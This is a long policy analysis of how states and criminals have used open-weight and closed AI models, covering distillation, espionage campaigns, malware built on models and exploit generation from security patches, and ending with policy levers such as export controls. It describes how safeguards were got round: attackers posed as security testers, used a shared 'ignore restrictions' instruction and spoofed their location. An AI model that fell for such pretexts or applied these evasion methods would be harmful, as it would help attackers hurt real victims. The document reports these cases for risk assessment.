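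### Chinese military research on distillation

Some of the best evidence of military interest in copying models comes from researchers' own papers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung's August 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reviewed dozens of papers that Chinese researchers had published since 2024.

Members of a People's Liberation Army unit, possibly in the Rocket Force, used output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. They reported that the summaries were about as accurate and complete as GPT-3.5's. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT. They corrected the weaker answers by hand and reported that the process greatly improved performance.

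Other projects were for surveillance. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a program for sorting text and proposed using it to monitor social media. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilled larger models into ones that could run on the processors inside street cameras and recognise faces. Cheung thinks most such surveillance work starts from Chinese models.

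These projects mostly combined two of the cheaper routes. The researchers collected answers from an existing model, then used them to train a small model for a narrow task. They didn't need a recipe for building a frontier model, and their results provide little evidence about whether the PLA could build one.

The teacher models were also old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and by the time the paper on code summaries appeared in 2025, anyone could download a better model. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so these papers show the minimum that the researchers can do now. That inference is reasonable, but we can't tell from the papers how much further the work has gone or whether any military unit relies on the models.

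Cheung's evidence that researchers are trying to hide their copying is mixed. One paper, from researchers linked to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, describes how to remove the hidden marks that can reveal which model produced a text. Cheung also cites a University of Science and Technology of China paper as work on avoiding detection during distillation. But its title refers to attacks on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together, so it may have little to do with copying commercial models. Overall, Cheung judges that distilling Western models plays a problematic but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

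### Espionage through closed services

Spies who want a general-purpose assistant have often used a commercial one. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group posed to Claude as employees of a security company carrying out defensive tests, then used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human help, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

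Russian intelligence appears to have used Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It said its findings fitted earlier reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Claude ran much of the operation, and people stepped in mainly to adjust its instructions.

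This is a surprising choice for an intelligence service, which could easily run an open-weight model on its own computers. The operators instead sent details of their work to an American company that could read them and eventually shut the operators out. They most likely chose Claude because it was more capable or more convenient, and its safeguards didn't hinder them enough to outweigh that advantage.

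Other state-linked users had simpler needs. Iranian hackers used AI models to look up official email addresses, and a North Korean group used Gemini to build profiles of possible targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A good open-weight model could do either job. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to plan campaigns, getting around Anthropic's block on access from Iran with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. Anthropic's September report also covers surveillance, biological research and software for weapons, with cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

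Small groups have also run operations on a scale that once required a government. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted roughly fifty organisations and kept AI agents searching for software flaws around the clock. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates, but they weren't beginners. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

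None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models, those in the Fable or Mythos class. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse in the September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 at narrow hacking tasks, so a group that lost its Claude accounts in the summer of 2026 could probably have continued at least some of its work with a downloaded model.

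Public reports probably overstate the share of misuse that happens on closed services. Anthropic and Google can see how people use Claude and Gemini, but they have no records from models run on other people's servers. Google has a somewhat wider view because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations. Its May report still found both state-backed and criminal groups using commercial models.

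### Open weights in Russian operations

The Russian propaganda network CopyCop is a well-documented case of a state-backed operation that runs its own models. In 2025 it set up more than 300 websites, most of them posing as local news outlets, largely to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the network's AI servers.

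Recorded Future, a security company, thinks the network used one of two modified versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It based this on Dougan's own statements, software visible in a television interview, and a published article that still contained a model-generated note giving the model's knowledge cutoff date. The exact version is therefore a guess, but the evidence that Dougan ran a model himself is strong.

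Dougan wanted a model that would take Russia's side. At a Moscow conference in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning one. Recorded Future doesn't report whether he succeeded.

By running its own model, the network avoided refusals and bans, but the results were often sloppy. Some articles still contained the model's comments about how it had rewritten them, and the operators had trouble getting it to format text as required. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions. The model was also very small, which could explain many of these problems.

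Russian state media used Claude for similar work and got more polished text. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users had produced articles and captions for outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. In the Central African Republic, another Russian operator used Claude to write scripts for a radio station and staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

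Some clients don't need access to a model, because they can pay a company that has it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Most of the articles got little response from real readers.

Attackers can also use open-weight models without running them on their own computers. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, found malicious software called LAMEHUG in emails to government bodies. The program used a language model to turn written task descriptions into commands that collected documents from infected computers, according to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated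 Commands* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the program reached through Hugging Face's online service.

CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, also names APT28 and calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build a language model into its attack in this way.

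By using Hugging Face's copy, the attackers avoided running the model themselves but gave up the main advantage of open weights, because the host could cut them off. Google took similar action against the people behind PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sent requests to Gemini. For an attacker, an open-weight model on someone else's service has many of the drawbacks of a closed one.

### What criminal groups use

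In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment not to publish it. A year later, it described several groups working in a similar way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for this kind of extortion, used Claude in break-ins that sometimes took only a few hours from first access to large-scale theft. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims and used one of the keys in further attacks for about three weeks.

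Another Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but none worked. Someone with these skills evidently thought stealing access to a better model was more promising than building one.

Criminals also sell one another chatbots under names such as WormGPT. Researchers who examined these products have generally found that they run on existing models, although the names can suggest that the criminals developed their own. Greig (2025), in *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, reported on versions built on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Another underground service, Xanthorox, relied on commercial models, according to a summary of Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

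Nytheon AI, a more elaborate criminal platform, offered text, code and image analysis. Its makers chose several open-weight models, compressed them to run on ordinary computers and gave them all the same instruction to ignore restrictions. The security company Cato Networks (2025) examined the platform and concluded that the makers' work was selecting and combining the models, since the weights were freely available.

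Criminals can also use open-weight models whose safeguards others have already removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of such models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* lists them as one of three options for criminals, along with models designed by criminals and legitimate models that users have jailbroken. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that criminal services increasingly run on altered models, but that researchers have trouble finding these among the vast number of models on sites like Hugging Face.

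Buyers in this market can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' login details and sold them to other resellers.

No criminal group is publicly known to have trained a capable model from scratch. A group that could afford to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run would get a model that was among the best in late 2024, but it could download a better one for free. Published training recipes give criminals little more reason to train their own, because even much cheaper training costs more than a free download.

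As open-weight models improve, they are becoming more attractive to criminals. Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that attackers could now build their own tools with it instead of buying malicious chatbots or stolen keys. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-generated attack code in circulation wasn't very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

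Investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used. In May, Google reported its first case of criminals apparently using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The code had the tidy, textbook style of a language model and included an invented severity score. Google was confident that the criminals had used a model, but it could say only that it didn't think the model was Gemini. They could have used a rival's closed service or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

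### GigaChat and the value of a recipe

DeepSeek's recipe clearly helped one state-linked developer. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned, released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview in late 2025, about a year after DeepSeek published its V3 report. In its own description, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the bank acknowledges that V3 "inspired" the design.

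The two models share three main features. Both use only a small part of the network for each token (36 billion of 702 billion weights in GigaChat and 37 billion of 671 billion in V3). Both also compress the information they store about earlier text, which saves memory, and learn to predict more than one token at a time. Sberbank's developers estimate that this last feature makes GigaChat about 40 percent faster.

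The developers say they trained GigaChat from scratch on their own text. Nobody outside the bank appears to have checked this, but GigaChat and V3 differ in size, which makes it unlikely that the developers simply fine-tuned V3. The training text included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, and the developers don't say which models generated it. They may therefore have relied on other models' outputs as well as on DeepSeek's paper.

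Following the design didn't immediately produce a model as good as DeepSeek's. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* gives Sberbank's results for two versions of GigaChat and for DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. On the eleven tests given to all three, the GigaChat preview averaged 60 percent and DeepSeek 65. GigaChat 3.1 averaged 67 after the team improved its data and post-training. Four of those tests are in Russian, which probably favours GigaChat. The newer version was still very weak at practical programming, solving only 8.6 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software.

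Sberbank has since done more of its own design work. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in 2026, combines DeepSeek's memory-saving method with a different kind of layer, and its developers say they ran more than 1,500 experiments to refine the recipe. It solved 42.6 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, close to the 44.8 percent that Sberbank measured for DeepSeek's V3.2. By then DeepSeek had released V4, which itself trailed the leading American models. DeepSeek's recipe gave Sberbank a good starting point, but keeping up still took a research team, a lot of computing and many experiments.

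Sberbank could have downloaded V3 instead of training its own model. Training one gave the bank control over the text that went into the model and freed it from relying on a foreign developer's weights. That independence matters to a government, but much less to a criminal who just wants a working tool.

GigaChat's weights are also public, under a licence that lets anyone alter and reuse them. In this case, a published recipe led to another downloadable model, as people who fear open recipes expect. But stronger Chinese models were already available, so the release probably added little to what an attacker could do.

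A published recipe can also help someone who only wants to improve a downloaded model. A military laboratory or a well-funded hacking group with enough chips could use DeepSeek's R1 method to train a model for a specialised technical task whose answers a program can check. The method would be of little use to Dougan, because no program can reliably check whether an article is persuasive. His plan to fine-tune a model on TASS articles didn't depend on anything DeepSeek had published.

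## Whether wider access has led to harm

Wider access leads to harm only if it gives people a model they couldn't otherwise have had, and they use it to do damage they couldn't otherwise have done. Tests measure what a model can do, not whether anyone uses it dangerously or how much damage they cause. In hacking, there is strong evidence of capability and there have been many attacks, but very little evidence links a particular attack to an open-weight model. In biology, there is little evidence beyond tests and a laboratory trial.

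### "Black October"

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. In Irregular's tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Little visible harm followed for more than a month. Then, around 20 October, Lambert reported, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws within days that people began to speak of "Black October".

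The most alarming flaws were in PHP, a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70 percent of websites. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on some of those servers without logging in. GitLab, which many organisations use to store their source code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it affected versions going back 12 years. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a developer's list of the week's troubles, describes six more incidents, including one in which someone posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

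The PHP case is the best documented publicly. Most of the table comes from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports Amazon's detection of an attack, and Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the November repairs.

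| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees signs of one of the problems, but nobody finds a practical way to attack it |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
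| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases repairs |
| November | PHP repairs seven critical flaws, including one that the October repair had not fully fixed |

EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws, according to OpenAI. Silcock adds that Wiz worked with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are closed, and Calif had its result three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the most famous discovery of Black October did not depend on that model's weights.

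We know much less about the attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The recorded dates are consistent with this, but they show only when defenders first noticed an attack, and attackers may have known of the flaws long before then. The attempt Amazon recorded came three days before the leak, so somebody had either found the flaw independently or heard about it early. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks by then, so the attacker could have used them, but could also have used a closed model or no model.

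According to the PHP Foundation, researchers demonstrated a full PHP2Shell attack on one common type of server with its default settings, though other set-ups were harder to attack. Silcock also reports a suspicion that PHP2Shell was overblown, since language models sometimes produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions, but the demonstration makes that objection look weak here.

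Much of the known damage came from the emergency itself, as many operators took servers offline while they waited for repairs. Silcock lists Wikimedia, DeviantArt, much of the British government and Japanese banking systems among those affected. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how Alpine Linux, which makes a Linux operating system, rebuilt its GitLab server after an attempted break-in. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident at the end of the month. Lambert mentions it but warns that thieves robbed such exchanges long before AI could help them, so another theft is weak evidence that anything has changed.

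The number of disclosed flaws is an even worse measure of harm. Most disclosures mean that someone found a problem and told the people who could fix it. We would expect disclosures to rise sharply if defenders were using AI successfully, and the rise would look much the same however well attackers were doing.

### From a flaw to a break-in

To cause harm, someone who finds a flaw must still turn it into a reliable attack, get that attack to a target, get past the target's other protections, and then do something profitable or destructive before anyone stops them. Models have improved most at the early steps. The later steps depend more on the victim and on criminal skills such as laundering a ransom.

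Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Few people used to have the expertise to work backwards from the fix to an attack, but Anthropic found that this limit "has largely fallen away" with frontier models.

Researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 security patches for the Windows kernel. The model found a way to crash the system using 18 of the flaws they fixed, the first in 31 minutes. Within 18 hours, it had turned eight of the flaws into attacks that took full control of a computer. Microsoft's patches typically take seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's enrolled devices, and the devices usually don't have to restart until day 11, according to SecurityWeek.

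Organisations have good reasons to be slow to install repairs. They often test a repair first, because a faulty one can crash their systems, and many repairs require downtime. Some organisations don't know what software they are running. InfoQ reports that on the day of the PHP release, operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell that it had arrived. Alpine Linux upgraded GitLab and then discovered that the flaw was still there, because it was in Ruby, separate software that GitLab depends on.

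Delays in installing security updates favour attackers, because an attacker can develop an exploit once and try it on everyone who hasn't updated, while each defender has to install the update separately. Attackers exploited one recent flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in less than ten hours, according to Digital Today, which cites a Google report. This speed doesn't prove that AI was involved, since skilled people can also work quickly.

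Being able to turn software fixes into attacks faster may still add less harm than it appears to. Criminals already know many flaws and tested ways to exploit them, and many potential victims are years behind on updates. A gang that can already break into more companies than it has time to rob gains little from another way in. The added risk falls mostly on organisations that install updates within days or weeks, which used to keep them safe because few attackers could move faster.

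### Epoch AI's Firefox exercise

Anthropic ran its Windows experiment on a closed model that few people could use. Epoch AI tried something similar with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October.

Mozilla often publishes fixes to Firefox in its public code before users receive them in an update. For each Firefox version tested, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded every time, for about $1,000 per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so even users who install updates promptly could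 have been exposed for days.

Besides reading the repair, the model had to work out why its attempts crashed, drop approaches that failed and add further stages until the attack worked. In one attempt, it found a way into the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked it from the file. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

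The $1,000 figure covers only a successful attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic offline test environment, and the six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A criminal might spend less on preparation, but the exercise doesn't show that a beginner with $1,000 could have done the same. The team spent about $100,000 more trying to break into Chrome and failed, but it doesn't find this very reassuring because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

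Epoch AI paid for access to GLM-5.3 through online services, including Z.ai's own, and none refused or intervened. The team had called the task a security exercise, but Ament and colleagues say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. The team used the model through services that could have blocked it, so the result would have been the same if Z.ai had kept the weights private and sold the same access. Public weights do make misuse harder to stop, because an attacker banned by one company can go to another or run the model privately.

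The team attacked nobody outside Epoch AI, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Defenders use the same models

According to SC Media, Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old. If the owners repair them, attackers can no longer exploit flaws they might have found later with the same model. Epoch AI's exercise led to the repair of a flaw in Firefox.

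But PHP had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them. A developer had noticed signs of one of the October flaws two years earlier. The PHP security team drew up several possible repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses, and the team could not agree on one. It had few qualified people and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so it let the work stall. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The repair became urgent when Calif produced a working attack in August, but it still took ten weeks.

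AI also gives such teams more reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. PHP had funding, offers of help from several AI companies and a place in an OpenAI security programme, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have none of these.

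Publishing repairs also creates the opening that Epoch AI exploited. When defenders use a closed model to find a flaw and then publish the repair, attackers can study the repair with an open model that isn't good enough to find the flaw itself. An open-weight model can therefore be dangerous while it is still months behind closed models, and more dangerous as defenders repair more flaws.

Ament and colleagues still recommend fixing flaws, but keeping security repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. These changes would help against attacks that use either closed or open models.

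### What the hacking evidence can attribute

Open weights widened access, because by September anyone could download the kind of model that only Anthropic and its chosen partners had in April.

The evidence about actual attacks is much weaker, because the known facts about October don't show which models the attackers used. We may never find out, since someone can write an attack with a private model and send only the finished code, leaving no trace of the model. Open-weight models could therefore be behind many of the recent attacks or hardly any.

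The best documented misuse involved closed models such as Claude, and closed models also found the PHP flaws. This part of the change in hacking would have happened without open weights.

Published training recipes could have contributed only indirectly, by helping Z.ai build the model. They plausibly did help, since Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, and the R1 method suits hacking because software can check whether an attack worked. But nobody has shown how much the recipes helped.

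### The worst case for gpt-oss

A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to consider both how the model behaves at release and what others could later train it to do. OpenAI tried to find out the latter in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

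For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the retrained versions with open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

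This test is better than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it accounts for changes a determined user could make to the model. OpenAI also had more expertise than most attackers would have. But it was judging a product it wanted to release. And as with any test of marginal risk, each model in a series could pass while the total risk grew.

The result will also become outdated, because training methods improve and newer open-weight models start out far more capable. A year after OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little to the risk of hacking, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. The biology result might be just as outdated, and only a similar study of a current model would show whether it is.

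Newer public assessments of open-weight models give less information about biology. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but CAISI points out that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A low refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct or would help anyone more than a textbook would.

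### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

In the trial, good advice from models didn't reliably lead beginners to do good laboratory work, so models' high scores on written biology tests don't by themselves show that they make beginners competent.

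The trial is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. If AI had raised the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, a trial with 153 people split into equal groups would have missed the effect about three times in four. The models were also from mid-2025, and later ones may give better guidance. The participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned people with ordinary scientific training, who already know how to handle equipment and can tell when an experiment has gone wrong.

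The participants had a laboratory, though. Someone working in secret would first have to set one up and obtain the materials, and the trial didn't test whether a model would help with that. In this respect, the trial probably understates how hard the task is.

### Why biology is slower than hacking

A model can carry out much of a computer attack by itself. When GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, it could run its code, see the crash, change something and try again many times within two days. Failed attempts used only a little computing, and once the attack worked, it could have been copied for free.

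A chatbot can't handle living material. It can only tell a person what to do, and the person may do it badly without noticing. Laboratory workers learn much of their skill by practice, including how to recognise that something looks wrong, and they may find it hard to describe to a model what they have seen. An experiment can take days to fail, and the cause may be unclear. The person also needs equipment and supplies, which cost money and can alert a seller or the police, and making more of something takes more physical work.

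Downloading a stronger model does not directly remove any of these obstacles, though better advice might help a person waste fewer attempts. The obstacles are also much lower for a trained biologist who already works in a laboratory. Because of them, a given rise in a model's test scores should increase the likelihood of an attack less, and more slowly, in biology than in hacking. But a successful biological attack could be far worse than a stolen database, and a software update could not end it.

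So far, there is little public evidence that open weights have increased biological risk. OpenAI found that a slight increase in capability was possible with gpt-oss, but this doesn't establish that anyone has come closer to making a weapon. The novice trial measured the value of a model's help, which doesn't depend on whether its weights are public. When the Belfer Center published its pre-mortem in October 2026, the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack was still hypothetical.

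None of these studies tested the effect of a published training recipe. Such a recipe could help a skilled team fine-tune a downloaded model for biology, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But DeepSeek's R1 method relies on software to check answers, and checking an answer about many laboratory procedures requires carrying out the experiment.

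## What restricting recipes, weights or chips would change

Governments and companies that want to slow the spread of dangerous models can restrict the publication of training methods, the release of weights, or access to advanced chips. Each restriction hinders different people. For example, limiting access to chips would do little to hinder a fraudster, who doesn't need a training cluster, while a laboratory with good researchers could train its own model if others withheld their weights.

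### Keeping methods secret

The leading American laboratories already publish little that a competitor could copy. OpenAI, for example, disclosed few details of its methods for GPT-4 and o1. Most detailed recipes come from companies that trail the frontier, such as DeepSeek, and non-profits such as Ai2. More secrecy would therefore mostly affect what trailing developers can learn from one another.

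OpenAI's o1 gives some idea of how long keeping a training method secret delays competitors. DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 in about four months, but it would have needed some of that time to train and test R1 even with full instructions, so the secrecy probably delayed DeepSeek by less than four months.

A method stays secret only if everyone who discovers it keeps quiet. If six laboratories independently find the same method and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

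Secrecy probably lasts longest for methods that show their value only in very large experiments. Keeping them secret might help a leading company or country keep its advantage, but it wouldn't stop distillation and would do little to prevent fraud or hacking by people who use existing models.

Restricting recipes would mainly hurt researchers outside the big companies. University groups built much of their 2025 work on R1's published method. If it had been kept secret, they would have had to rediscover it or work on something else.

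### Holding weights back

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to Axios, it had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Selected security partners could use the model during the delay, and people who maintain open-source software could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai said that an open world needed an "open shield" for defenders, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

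Simple techniques got past the stronger controls in most of Anthropic's attempts. The two weeks may have been more useful as a head start, but they were too short for difficult repairs. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks to fix the flaw that Calif had demonstrated three days before Z.ai's announcement.

Some of this delay may also have been for ordinary business reasons. Moonshot planned to sell access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them, and a brief period of exclusive sales fits that strategy.

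If Z.ai had never released the weights, attackers would probably have waited two or three months longer for a downloadable model of roughly the same ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and British tests found that model comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. To delay attackers much longer, every developer near the frontier, including those in China, would have to withhold its weights. Even then, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

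Withholding weights wouldn't affect criminals who steal access to Claude, but defenders who use open weights, as Hugging Face did in July, would lose a tool.

An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues against a ban, but says developers of open models should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as developers of closed models should. Open-model developers would have to do most of this before release, because afterward they can't change every copy.

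### What export law can reach

American export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally removed the category for weights in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

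Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The government can send an order to one company before publication, but afterwards people in many countries have copies and can pass them on, so refusing one company a licence achieves nothing. The United States has even less power over weights that Z.ai or Moonshot publishes from China, though it can restrict the American chips those companies use.

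Export law also does little to restrict published methods. The main export regulations exclude "published" information and "fundamental research", according to an article about biological information on Lawfare, a law and national security website. The information has to be generally available, so a company's proprietary information usually doesn't qualify. By that standard, DeepSeek's R1 paper is exempt because anyone can read it. An unpublished recipe isn't exempt, so export law could help keep it in the country, but its owner would need a licence only if the rules covered that kind of information.

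Congress could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights or training recipes, but they would probably challenge the law as a restriction on free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. Research papers have a stronger claim to protection than weights.

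The government has more power over closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawyers haven't settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

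The models were unavailable for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives, such as Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in the same month. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that export controls can buy time, but says that "friction is not safety". The government cut off models whose developer could monitor their use, while a somewhat weaker model was available for anyone to download.

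### Limiting chips and remote computing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026).

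The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

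"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Regulators calculate this figure from the number of operations the chips perform each second and the precision of those operations. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The table compares the threshold with some familiar uses. DeepSeek's H800 chips calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly.

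| Use | Chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server running a large open-weight model | 8 | 1% |
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 examples | 16 | 2% |
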